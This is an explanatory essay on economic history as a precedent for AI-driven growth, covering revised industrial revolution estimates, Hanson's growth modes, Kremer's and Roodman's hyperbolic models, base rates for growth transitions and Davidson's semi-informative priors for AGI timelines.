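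Much of the dispute was over how much weight to give the famous industries, such as cotton and iron. If cotton output grows by 8 percent a year and the rest of the economy by 1 percent, total growth is 2.4 percent when cotton makes up a fifth of the economy, but 1.5 percent when it makes up 7 percent. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but most Britons still worked on farms, in workshops or as servants, and their work changed little.

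The revision barely changed estimates of the economy's size in the mid-nineteenth century. If Britain reached the same level by growing more slowly, it must have been richer in 1700 than people had thought. Some of the growth that historians had credited to the industrial revolution must have come earlier.

Mokyr's *Editor's Introduction* describes a growing, though not universal, consensus in favour of the lower growth estimates, and reports that some historians wanted to drop the term "industrial revolution". Later estimates are slightly higher, but still far below the old figures.

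The revised estimates suggest that a growth transition is hard to spot early. Steam engines and cotton mills were spreading through Britain in the 1790s, but output per person was growing by only 0.35 percent a year, compared with 0.31 percent two generations before. Even a statistician with perfect national accounts would reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

Total output accelerated more clearly. Crafts estimated that it grew by 0.69 percent a year in 1700–60 and 1.32 percent in 1780–1801, but nearly all of the increase came from faster population growth. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, estimates that growth in Britain's total output peaked at only 2.3 percent a year, when Dickens and Marx were writing in London. American output grew about as fast between 2000 and 2025, at 2.2 percent a year.

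### When growth began

Historians' dates for the start of sustained growth differ by two centuries. Estimates that allow for the effect of plague on wages put the start of English productivity growth around 1600, almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. Clark (2014), in *The Industrial Revolution*, finds that the growth rate of the economy's efficiency rose from close to zero to close to 1 percent a year, apparently within 50 years of 1800. Others see no sustained strong growth in output per person in Britain or the Netherlands before 1750, and perhaps none before 1800. On that view, earlier growth came in bursts of a few decades, followed by long stagnation, and left both countries about as rich as the most developed parts of Italy and China had been centuries before.

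Some of this disagreement is about the definition of sustained growth. A rise of 2 or 3 percent a decade that continues for two centuries is sustained, but a person might not notice it in a lifetime. Someone who asks when growth rose above zero will choose an earlier date than someone who asks when it approached 1 percent a year.

The transition to industry took about 250 years if counted from 1600 to the mid-nineteenth century, but about 50 according to Clark's productivity figures. A forecaster who uses industrialisation as a guide to takeoff speed should say which figure they mean, because quoting only one can make the change look gradual or sudden.

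Hardly anyone disputes that the growth rate rose. Even Garfinkel, who is sceptical of nearly all the older data, is confident that it increased over the centuries around the industrial revolution. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, treats as undisputed that the modern phase of growth is far shorter and far faster than the phases before it. It is still an open question whether growth jumped to a new rate or continued a long acceleration, and the answer depends on the model a forecaster fits to the data.

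### Clancy's argument against the fifteenfold rise

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, Clancy (2026) sets out and then criticises a common argument about AI based on the English figures. Output per person in the United Kingdom grew by about 0.07 percent a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then accelerated, and from 1850 to 1913 it held at about 1.02 percent a year, roughly fifteen times the old rate. The argument is that if growth could rise fifteenfold once, people should be slow to dismiss a tenfold rise now. An educated person in the 1700s would have found a forecast of modern growth just as hard to believe.

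Clancy thinks this is overstated. He argues that single years with growth at ten times its long-run average were fairly common at the start of the industrial revolution. Today, it is much rarer for a year's growth to reach ten times the world's long-run average.

Some invented numbers show why. Ten times the pre-industrial average of 0.07 percent is only 0.7 percent. Suppose yearly growth before industrialisation followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, meaning that a typical year was about that far from the average. Growth would then have exceeded 0.7 percent in about 45 years out of every 100. Now suppose a modern economy grows by 2 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Ten times its average is 20 percent, which is nine standard deviations above the average, so it would practically never grow that fast in a year.

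Clancy also measures the industrial revolution in standard deviations, dividing the rise in average growth by the size of the yearly swings. He calculates that a rise of the same number of standard deviations today would bring growth in the leading economies to about 2.8 percent a year. That would be a real improvement, but far below the 20 percent or more that some people expect from AI.

### Testing the yardstick

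Clancy's yardstick is suited to judging what people at the time would have found surprising. A farmer in 1700 had lived through many years when output rose by 1 percent or much more, so a forecast of 1 percent growth for the following year would have seemed ordinary.

But in 1700 it would have seemed absurd to forecast that growth of 1 percent a year would continue. At 1.02 percent a year, output per person rises by 32 percent in under 28 years, a gain that took four centuries at the old rate. After a century at the new rate, people are 2.8 times as rich. People in England had seen good harvests, but no one had seen a gain like that.

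Yearly swings are a poor measure of lasting change because most of them cancel out. When a bad harvest cuts output by 10 percent and a normal one follows, growth is minus 10 percent in one year and plus 11 percent in the next. Both figures raise the standard deviation, but output ends where it began. Average growth over a long period depends only on where output starts and finishes:

average yearly growth ≈ ln(output at the end / output at the start) / number of years.

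The harvests in between do not affect the formula's result. If English harvests had been half as variable, with the same long-run path of incomes, the industrial revolution would count as twice as many standard deviations. Clancy's method would then give a larger figure for today, although Britain in 1913 would have been no richer. There is no obvious reason why a forecast about AI should depend on how much harvests varied in medieval England.

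The transition may also have reduced the swings in growth. There is evidence that long-run growth improved mostly because economies shrank less often and by less, rather than because they grew much faster in good years. If so, anyone who measures the transition against the old volatility is treating part of the change as background noise.

Comparing fifty-year averages instead of single years removes the effect of harvests but does not restore the tenfold figure. American growth per person has stayed so close to 2 percent for 150 years that its fifty-year averages hardly vary, so even a shift of several standard deviations could amount to a percentage point or less. Any measure of this kind assumes that a growth transition will be in proportion to ordinary variation. But a transition happens when the process that produces growth changes, and variation under the old process is a weak guide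 to the new one.

Clancy's figure of 2.8 percent is also close to the result of a much simpler rule, which is to add the past increase in growth to today's rate. British growth per person rose by 0.95 of a percentage point, from 0.07 to 1.02 percent, and adding that to a present rate of 2 percent gives 2.95 percent. Multiplying 2 percent by the ratio of the two British rates, about fifteen, gives 29 percent, almost the threshold for explosive growth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to add the increase or multiply by the ratio.

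The argument against measuring the change as a ratio is that the ratio depends on a tiny and uncertain starting rate. With Broadberry's 0.13 percent in place of 0.07, the rise to 1.02 percent is about eightfold. With the 0.01 percent that Halperin gives for the period before 1750, it is about a hundredfold. Historians could change the ratio many times over by revising the medieval figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even if the nineteenth-century figures stayed the same.

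Farming offers a rough test of the two rules, though Clancy's method can't be used because there are no yearly figures. On the rough population series, farming raised world growth from about 0.0007 percent a year to between 0.02 and 0.08 percent. In 1500, growth was 0.06 percent. A forecaster then who expected the next transition to add the same number of percentage points as farming had would have predicted growth of at most about 0.15 percent. One who expected it to multiply growth by the same factor, somewhere between 25 and 120, would have predicted between 1.5 and 7 percent. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year.

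Multiplying would have worked far better on that occasion. But a single case that relies on the farming figures, the worst in the record, is weak evidence for expecting 29 percent. It does count against treating 2.8 percent as the natural size of another industrial revolution. Clancy is right that the fifteenfold ratio cannot by itself support a forecast of tenfold growth. Industrialisation does show that average growth can leave the range it has kept to for centuries and stay outside it.

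### The two precedents side by side

The table shows two measures of industrialisation: British output per person, which has the best long record, and world output, which can be compared with the figures for farming. The earliest world figures are for population.

| | Farming, world output | Industry, British output per person | Industry, world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth before, per year | About 0.0007%, and almost certainly below 0.005% | 0.07% (1252–1652) or 0.13% (1086–1700) | About 0.06% (1–1500 CE) |
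| Growth after, per year | About 0.02% to 3000 BCE, then 0.08% to 1 CE | 1.02% (1850–1913) | About 3% today |
| Rise, as a multiple | Roughly 25 to 120 | Roughly 8 to 15 | Roughly 50 |
| Duration | Four to seven millennia for the spread | About 50 to 250 years, depending on the measure and starting date | More than two centuries, and incomplete in some countries |
| Quality of evidence | Very poor: guesses at world population, with radiocarbon dates and cemeteries for some regions | Good for the nineteenth century, fair back to the thirteenth | Poor before the nineteenth century, good for recent decades |

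## Choosing a model of long-run growth

By the usual estimates, world economic growth rose from about 0.0007 percent a year before farming to 3 percent today. Researchers have interpreted this rise in three ways: as a series of steady growth rates, each far faster than the one before; as one continuous acceleration; and as a single break around industrialisation. The historical data are too poor to rule any of them out easily, but their forecasts differ greatly. Extending the first forward gives an economy that doubles every two weeks, while the third is compatible with 3 percent growth indefinitely.

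### Separate growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly constant rate a growth mode. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a sequence of such modes. He took DeLong's output series, replaced its Stone Age figures with newer population estimates, and looked for a few exponential curves that together would reproduce the resulting series.

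The idea resembles two bank accounts. A small deposit at a high interest rate eventually overtakes a large deposit at a low one, and from then on the total grows at nearly the high rate. Hanson's simplest model just adds the modes together. The version he prefers combines an old mode with output x and a new mode with output y by this formula:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, C is the sum of x and y. When a is very large, C is essentially the larger of the two, so growth switches to the new mode almost at once. When a is close to zero, the switch is very slow. The growth rate of C is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is y^a / (x^a + y^a). To cover three modes, Hanson combines hunting with farming, then combines the result with industry. The table shows his best fit, along with the growth of animal brains, which he treats as the mode before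 hunting.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Doublings of output | Faster than the previous mode by | Transition parameter a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | About 16 (of brain size) | | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | About 150 times | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | About 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | More than 9.2 | About 140 times | 0.094 |

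Hanson reads the transition parameters as evidence of how the old and new ways of living interacted. He takes the 2.4 for farming as a sign that it mostly replaced hunting, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. He takes the 0.094 for industry as a sign that industry and the older economy helped each other. Better farming released workers for industry, and industrial techniques improved farming.

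By the formula, the new mode's weight takes about 4.4 / (a × the difference in growth rates) years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. That is about 2,400 years for farming, or less than three of farming's doubling times, and about 430 years for industry, or nearly seventy of industry's doubling times.

### From three ratios to two weeks

To project the next mode, Hanson assumes that the doubling time will shrink by the same factor as in one of the earlier transitions. He divides industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three factors in the table and gets 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

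The precision comes from three numbers that happen to be similar, and each has a problem. The factor of 150 compares the hunting economy with the size of animal brains, which doesn't measure output. The factor of 250 depends on how many people were alive two million years ago. Hanson used a genetic estimate of about ten thousand. David Roodman, who later built a rival model, objects in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that such an estimate covers only the breeding population from which modern people descend.

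The factor of 140 is based on a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of nearly 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explains this by proposing that the economy is only halfway through a slow transition to that rate. His formula gives growth of nearly 6 percent in 2026, while the IMF projects 3.0 percent. Some of the gap arises because DeLong's preferred data series includes an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to account for new and better goods. This adds only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, so most of the gap remains.

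If we use today's actual doubling time of 23 years instead of 6.3 years, industry is only about 40 times faster than farming. The economy would then double in between one and seven months in the next growth mode.

Hanson's simpler model, which adds four exponential curves, gives an even wider range of forecasts. It fits the data almost as well as the more complex model, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. But it splits the industrial era into one mode in which the economy doubles every 58 years and another in which it doubles every 15, which makes two of the speed-ups much smaller. The next doubling time could then be about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. A forecaster can therefore get from under three weeks to four years from the same data, depending on how they join the curves.

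The predicted dates of the next transition are no firmer. If industry lasts for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, Hanson's preferred model puts the transition in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently moves those dates to 2067 and 2075. When Hanson refitted both models to data from before 1900, the preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, and the simple sum predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" a growth mode in which output doubles in days.

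Roodman also objects on theoretical grounds that the model, read literally, implies that the growth processes behind farming and industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors and took two million years to become visible. Hanson suggests a more natural cause, that a mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That would explain why modes arrive in sequence, but not why each is faster than the last by a similar factor.

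### Kremer's argument that more people produce more ideas

Continuous acceleration has a clearer theory behind it. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to develop however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

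The model has two parts. Output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population, and α is less than 1 because land is fixed and each extra worker adds less than the last. Population grows until income per person is back at subsistence, so a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 1/(1 − α) percent more people. Technology, in turn, improves at a rate g × p, where g measures how inventive each person is. Putting these together gives

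growth rate of population = k × p, where k = g / (1 − α).

Under this rule, each doubling of the population doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the following ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years, so the population becomes infinite by the end of that time.

The equation gives the same result. Population grows by k × p² a year, so 1/p falls by k every year. After 1 / (k × p) years, where p is the population at the starting date, 1/p reaches zero and population becomes infinite. Kremer estimated that each extra billion people added 0.524 of a percentage point to annual growth. With 3.02 billion people in 1960, the formula gives 63 years, or 2023. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population estimates and announced, apparently as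 a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

Economists call growth hyperbolic when its rate rises as the economy gets larger. Kremer tested for it by comparing population with its later growth rate in 37 periods since one million BCE. The two rose together, and the relationship also held in three other sets of population estimates. But those estimates are mostly guesses about the same poorly known past, so their agreement is weak support.

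His evidence from separated regions depends less on those guesses. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced by 1500, and they were. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. Kremer puts the odds of that order arising by chance at 1 in 24. But four regions are a small sample, and they differed in more than size. To reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, his model also needs a value of k about six times the one he estimated from world population.

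Population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell, which Kremer's basic equation cannot explain. His fuller model can, because people in it have fewer children once they become rich enough. Technology eventually improves too fast for population to keep up, so incomes rise and birth rates fall. The feedback from people to ideas to more people then weakens, and growth can become steady. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also presents a model in which living standards barely move for thousands of years and then rise dramatically. A sharp upturn in income per person therefore does not prove that growth as a whole changed abruptly.

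### Roodman's random version

Roodman applied the idea to total output and added chance. Leaving aside chance and a very small term for depreciation, the equation is

growth rate of output = s × y^B,

where y is gross world product, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, it follows Kremer's rule. Any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date, which is 1 / (B × the current growth rate) years away.

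Plagues, wars and lucky inventions have lasting effects on real economies. Roodman therefore used the mathematics that financial economists apply to share prices, in which random shocks arrive at every moment and affect everything that follows. Each run of the fitted model produces an alternative history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an account for general readers, presents twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and some have still not exploded by 5000 CE.

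Fitted to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the model gives a B of 0.55, and actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. The median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years. When Roodman made the earliest output figures nearly three times larger or smaller, with the change shrinking towards the present, the date moved only to 2043 or 2050.

The model does worse on the two periods that matter most here. When Roodman fitted it only to the data before each date, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. From 1960 onwards, growth was steadily slower than predicted. These runs of errors in one direction suggest that the industrial revolution was more than an ordinary random shock, and that something has held growth back since 1960.

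The slowdown also undermines the projected date. By the formula above, output would have had to be growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 to become infinite 28 years later, but it had grown by an average of 3.7 percent a year over the previous nineteen years. Starting from today's 3 percent and keeping B at 0.55 puts the date about 60 years away, in the second half of the 2080s.

Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that matters at very high growth rates, such as limits on natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that production uses up, simulated output shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could change sharply in either direction.

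### Garfinkel's case for a single transition

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel accepts that growth rose around the industrial revolution and asks whether it had been rising before that. Using data up to 1700, he estimates the exponent Roodman calls B for population at roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean no acceleration, and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the data are so bad. He mainly argues that the same data cannot support the claim of a long acceleration either.

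Without trustworthy figures, he leans towards a single transition for other reasons. Most prominent economic historians describe the industrial revolution as a break. The revolution was also very local. China had about thirty times Britain's population and was similarly advanced, but made little technical progress in the same period. It would be odd for growth to take off in a small country if the number of people were the main cause. Before industry, almost all energy came from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, which loosely limited what anyone could produce until coal removed that limit.

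Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show acceleration. But he thought that a forecaster who discards them should go back to whatever they had reason to believe beforehand. For him, that is continuous acceleration, because it is the simpler hypothesis.

Roodman's model is simpler than Hanson's preferred one because it has four parameters, the numbers a modeller can adjust to make a curve fit, instead of eight. With more parameters, a modeller can match more of the bumps in a record, including those caused only by errors or luck, so a close fit is weaker evidence for the model. Christiano fitted curves to simulated histories in which growth accelerated continuously but with random shocks, and found that two unrelated exponentials joined together often looked like a good fit. An apparent break in a noisy series is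 therefore weak evidence of a real one.

Christiano also argued that the whole span matters more than the details within it. Christiano assumed that population grew fivefold between 1 and 1700 CE. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous ten thousand years, but the usual estimates show only about 40-fold growth, so growth must have been slower earlier. The same estimates put growth between 1 and 1700 at only about 3.6-fold, but even that rate implies an earlier rise of about 1,800-fold. However, if the estimate for 1 CE is too low and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, which is not far from the usual estimates. The argument therefore depends on the 1 CE figure being roughly right, and Christiano had already conceded that it might not be.

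Garfinkel replied that simplicity is only one consideration. He found it hard to believe that one equation could describe foragers, farmers and factory workers, and listed seven differences between pre-industrial and modern economies, including energy, transport, education and law. Christiano answered that the more differences there are, the less likely a sudden change is, unless there is some reason for them all to change together. Garfinkel summarises one such reason from the economic historian Robert Allen. In Allen's account, growing trade raised English wages, and the combination of high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. Those machines then started a cycle of further invention. Christiano thought that if growth had already sped up before the machines arrived, the earlier rise was what needed explaining.

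Christiano and Garfinkel ended up closer together than they started. Christiano accepted that the move from foraging to farming could have caused a real break, and Garfinkel said the two readings were about equally plausible. Christiano is right that noisy data do not favour a break. But a preference for fewer parameters is a weak reason to trust one equation to describe twelve thousand years of growth, especially when it fails to fit both the industrial revolution and the period since 1960.

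### What would tell them apart

Better population figures for the long farming era would help most in choosing a model. If Roodman's exponent, B, is 0.55, population should have grown about 2.5 times as fast between 1 and 1500 CE as in the three millennia before. If farming was a single growth mode, the rate should have stayed at about 0.08 percent a year. The usual estimates are 0.08 percent before 1 CE and 0.06 percent after, which fit a constant rate much better. Without random shocks, matching Roodman's exponent would require a population of about 63 million in 1 CE, instead of the estimated 170 million. The uncertainty range in one database that climate researchers use is just wide enough to allow an error that large, but the Roman and Chinese censuses behind the estimate make it unlikely. This test cannot distinguish Hanson's account from Garfinkel's, since both are compatible with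 a constant growth rate before industry.

Growth over the next few years offers another test. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. If each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before, as Roodman's exponent implies, the next should end around 2032. If output grows at 3 percent a year, it would end around 2042. Hanson's preferred model also requires growth to rise soon, towards 12 percent. Continued growth of 3 percent would count against both models and favour one with a single transition that is now over. An acceleration would be harder to interpret, because it would take time to see whether growth settled at a new rate, as in Hanson's model, or kept rising, as in Roodman's.

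Hanson's reading suggests also looking at individual activities within the economy. If a new growth mode starts small, some activity should be growing at the new rate before total output speeds up. His historical example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century. But he notes that most fast-growing activities slow down once the size of the economy limits them, so a boom in one industry is weak evidence of a new mode.

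### What each implies for another acceleration

| Reading | Chance of another acceleration | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modes (Hanson) | Likely within a century, if a faster mode is possible | A new steady rate, with output doubling in anything from under three weeks to four years |
| Continuous acceleration (Roodman) | Almost certain within the model | No fixed size: growth keeps rising until some limit stops it |
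| Single transition (Garfinkel) | The model gives no figure | The model gives no figure |

Someone who accepts a single transition can still expect another. Garfinkel reasons that if growth has jumped twice in human history, a simple guess puts the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. This estimate doesn't cover a specific period, so the next step is to convert it into a probability per century. It also counts farming as a jump, so a forecaster who thinks only industrialisation changed the growth rate has one case instead of two and would reasonably choose a lower number.

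The growth rate might also fall. If industrialisation was a burst of discoveries from a limited stock, growth should slow as the stock runs out. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find strong evidence that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. An increase of 2 a year is 2 percent growth when the level is 100, but only 1 percent when it is 200. The yearly amount can change, though. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity in the distant past looks like a series of straight lines with different slopes, which leaves room for rare transitions.

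*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues that a forecaster who trusts none of these models should still allow for faster growth, because growth has risen greatly before and 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. This is a sound reason not to set the chance at zero, but it doesn't help estimate how large the rise would be. The only precise figure for that is Hanson's two-week doubling time, which depends on three ratios, one of them taken from animal brains.

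## Choosing a reference class and computing a base rate

A forecaster turns Garfinkel's guess of at least one more jump into a chance per century by dividing the number of past transitions by the number of opportunities for one. There have been about two transitions, though a forecaster could count one by leaving out farming or three by adding the emergence of humans. Opportunities are much harder to count because they could be centuries, doublings of output or new technologies, and the estimate depends mostly on that choice.

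### Counting centuries

The usual population series for the farming era starts in 10,000 BCE, about 12,000 years ago. Two transitions in 120 centuries give a base rate of 1.7 percent per century.

That figure depends heavily on where the count starts. The 12,000-year period begins with farming, so it was certain to include one of the two transitions. A forecaster who starts counting just after farming began finds one transition in 120 centuries, or 0.8 percent per century. Starting much earlier also lowers the rate. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* puts the age of humanity at between 50,000 and 5 million years, depending on who counts as human. Two transitions in that time give a rate between 0.4 and 0.004 percent per century.

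Counting centuries also assumes that every century had the same chance of producing a growth-changing invention. About 4 million people were alive in 10,000 BCE, and more than 8 billion are alive now. If Kremer is roughly right that more people produce more ideas, a century today contains far more attempts at such an invention than a century did then.

### Counting doublings of output

One way to allow for this is to count doublings of world output instead of years. The hunting, farming and industry modes in Hanson's table add up to about 26 doublings, so two transitions give a rate of about 7.7 percent per doubling.

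To turn that into a rate per century, the forecaster needs to know how fast output is growing. At 3 percent a year it doubles about 4.3 times a century. The expected number of transitions per century is therefore 4.3 × 2/26, or 0.33. The chance of at least one is slightly lower, because the average includes a small chance of two or more:

chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−expected number) = 1 − e^(−0.33) ≈ 28 percent.

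This is about 17 times the figure from counting centuries, though both count the same two transitions. It is also less sensitive to the starting date, because output rarely doubled for most of human existence. Leaving out the hunting era and the transition that ended it gives one transition in about 17 doublings, or 22 percent per century. But the result depends on future growth. If world growth fell to 1 percent a year, a century would contain only 1.4 doublings, and the chance would drop to about 10 percent.

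Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, makes a similar adjustment by weighting each year by how much the world economy grew in it. The seven thousand years from 5000 BCE to 1956 then count as 220 years at the average pace of 1956–2020. Counting industrialisation as the one transition in those 220 years plus the 64 that followed gives a chance of about 30 percent per century at that pace. The agreement with the earlier 28 percent is weak confirmation, since both methods count economic growth. When Davidson assumes two transitions and weights years by technological progress instead, the chance is roughly 1 in 130 a year, which would compound to 54 percent over a century if it stayed constant.

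### Counting technologies

A forecaster can also ask what share of important technologies brought about a transition. In 2005 the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies:

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before the common era | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to the sixteenth century | Waterwheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
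| Late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| Twentieth century onwards | Motor vehicle, aeroplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology |

If two of 24 general-purpose technologies brought about a transition, the chance that any given one does so is about 8 percent. This rate is per technology rather than per century, so it suits someone who already accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology and wants to know whether it will bring about a transition, as steam did, or have a smaller effect, as the aeroplane did.

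Converting the chance per technology into a rate per century requires a guess at how many such technologies will arrive. Seven of the 24 date from the twentieth century. If another seven arrive in the next hundred years, each with about an 8 percent chance of causing a transition, the chance of at least one transition is about 46 percent. But recent technologies probably get onto lists like this one more easily than older ones. Lean production, a way of running factories with little stock and little waste, seems much less important than writing or iron, which are also on the list. Removing weak recent entries would raise the chance per technology and lower the number of technologies expected per century.

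It is also unclear which entries count as successes. Farming accounts for two entries, the domestication of plants and the domestication of animals, and industrialisation for at least two more, the steam engine and the factory. Counting entries instead of transitions gives at least four in 24, or 17 percent. If, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest, no technology has produced such a change by itself, the count could be zero.

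### The same numerator, side by side

| What counts as an opportunity | How many | Rate | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| A century, over 5 million years | 50,000 | 0.004% per century | 0.004% |
| A century, over 12,000 years | 120 | 1.7% per century | 1.7% |
| A doubling of world output | 26 | 7.7% per doubling | 28%, if output grows 3% a year |
| A year, weighted by technological progress | About 260 recent years' worth | 0.8% per year | 54%, if progress keeps its recent pace |
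| A general-purpose technology | 24 | 8% per technology | None without a guess at how many will arrive |

Changing the numerator from one to three would triple these figures, but the choice of denominator changes the chance per century by a factor of more than ten thousand.

Even with an agreed denominator, two cases are too few for a precise rate. If transitions arrive at random, a process that averaged 0.36 transitions over the whole record would yield two or more about one time in twenty, and a process that averaged 6.3 would yield two or fewer about as often. The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from less than a fifth of the calculated rate to more than three times it. With output doublings as the denominator, the estimate of 28 percent per century becomes a range of about 6 to 64 percent.

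### Laplace's rule of succession

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a probability from a short record. Laplace's example was the sunrise. Someone who knows nothing about astronomy and has seen the sun rise three times out of three should not conclude that it is certain to rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

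(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule works as if the observer had seen two extra trials before starting, one success and one failure. After three sunrises in three days, it gives a probability of 4/5 that the sun will rise the next day. After ten thousand sunrises, the two imaginary trials barely change the estimate.

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, and these matter a great deal when the real cases are few. For 120 centuries with two transitions, the rule gives 3/122, or 2.5 percent per century, compared with 1.7 percent from simple division. When the record contains no successes, the estimate comes entirely from the imaginary one. No new transition occurred in the past 150 years. If each of those years is treated as a trial, the rule puts the chance of a transition next year at 1/152 and the chance within the next century at 40 percent. This is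 much higher than the 2.5 percent from the longer record, even though that record includes two transitions.

Davidson attributes the problem to the rule's starting assumption that the first trial has even odds of success. Applied to AI research, which began as a field in 1956, the rule implies a 50 percent chance that researchers would build human-level AI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten. The prediction also changes with the length of a trial. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the ten-year figure is 83 percent, and if each lasts a month, it is 99 percent.

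The same mistake appears in the everyday argument that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By that reasoning, a building finished a month ago will probably come down in about another month. People expect it to stand much longer because they know how long other buildings last. Laplace's rule leaves out that kind of knowledge, which a reference class supplies.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

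Davidson's report keeps Laplace's method of updating on failure but replaces the even odds with a figure based on past research projects. It estimates when people will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The estimate uses almost no information about how AI works. Davidson asks the reader to imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has yet built AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises the basic model as treating each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success.

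The forecaster has to choose four things: when the trials began, what counts as a trial, the chance that the first trial succeeds, and how quickly to lose confidence after failures. Davidson expresses the last of these as a number of imaginary successes. Laplace's rule uses one, and Davidson mostly does the same. If the chance on the first trial is 1/N and n trials have failed, the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success somewhere in the next m trials is

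m / (N + n + m − 1).

If N is 2, as in Laplace's rule, then after 64 years without success from 1956 to 2020, the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16/81, or 20 percent. If N is 300, the chance is 16/379, or 4 percent.

The choice of N therefore matters most, and Davidson used four reference classes to narrow it down:

- Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Davidson lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allows for the failures missing from such a list. The class suggests a first-year chance of about 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one. He considers it the most informative of the four.
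- High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020. If there were ten of these, and it would be surprising to see even one of them arrive within a decade, the chance for each must be below about 1/100 a year.
- Technologies that transformed work and society. This is the class with two members, farming and industry, and it gives the limit of 1/130 a year.
- Notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year. The data are the best of the four, but the resemblance to building AGI is the weakest.

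Davidson settled on a first-year chance of success between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure, and thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. If the calculation starts with one imaginary success, a first-year chance of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years.

The next step is to choose what counts as a trial. Counting each calendar year as one trial doesn't account for how fast research effort is growing, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total amount of AI research ever done. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3 percent a year, and the number of AI papers by about 11 percent. If the number of papers is a fair guide to effort, AI has about two and a half times as many trials a year as a typical field.

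A third version defines a trial as a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train an AI system. To compare computing power with research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better methods had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so one doubling of research counts as about five doublings of computing power.

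| Trial | Chance of AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

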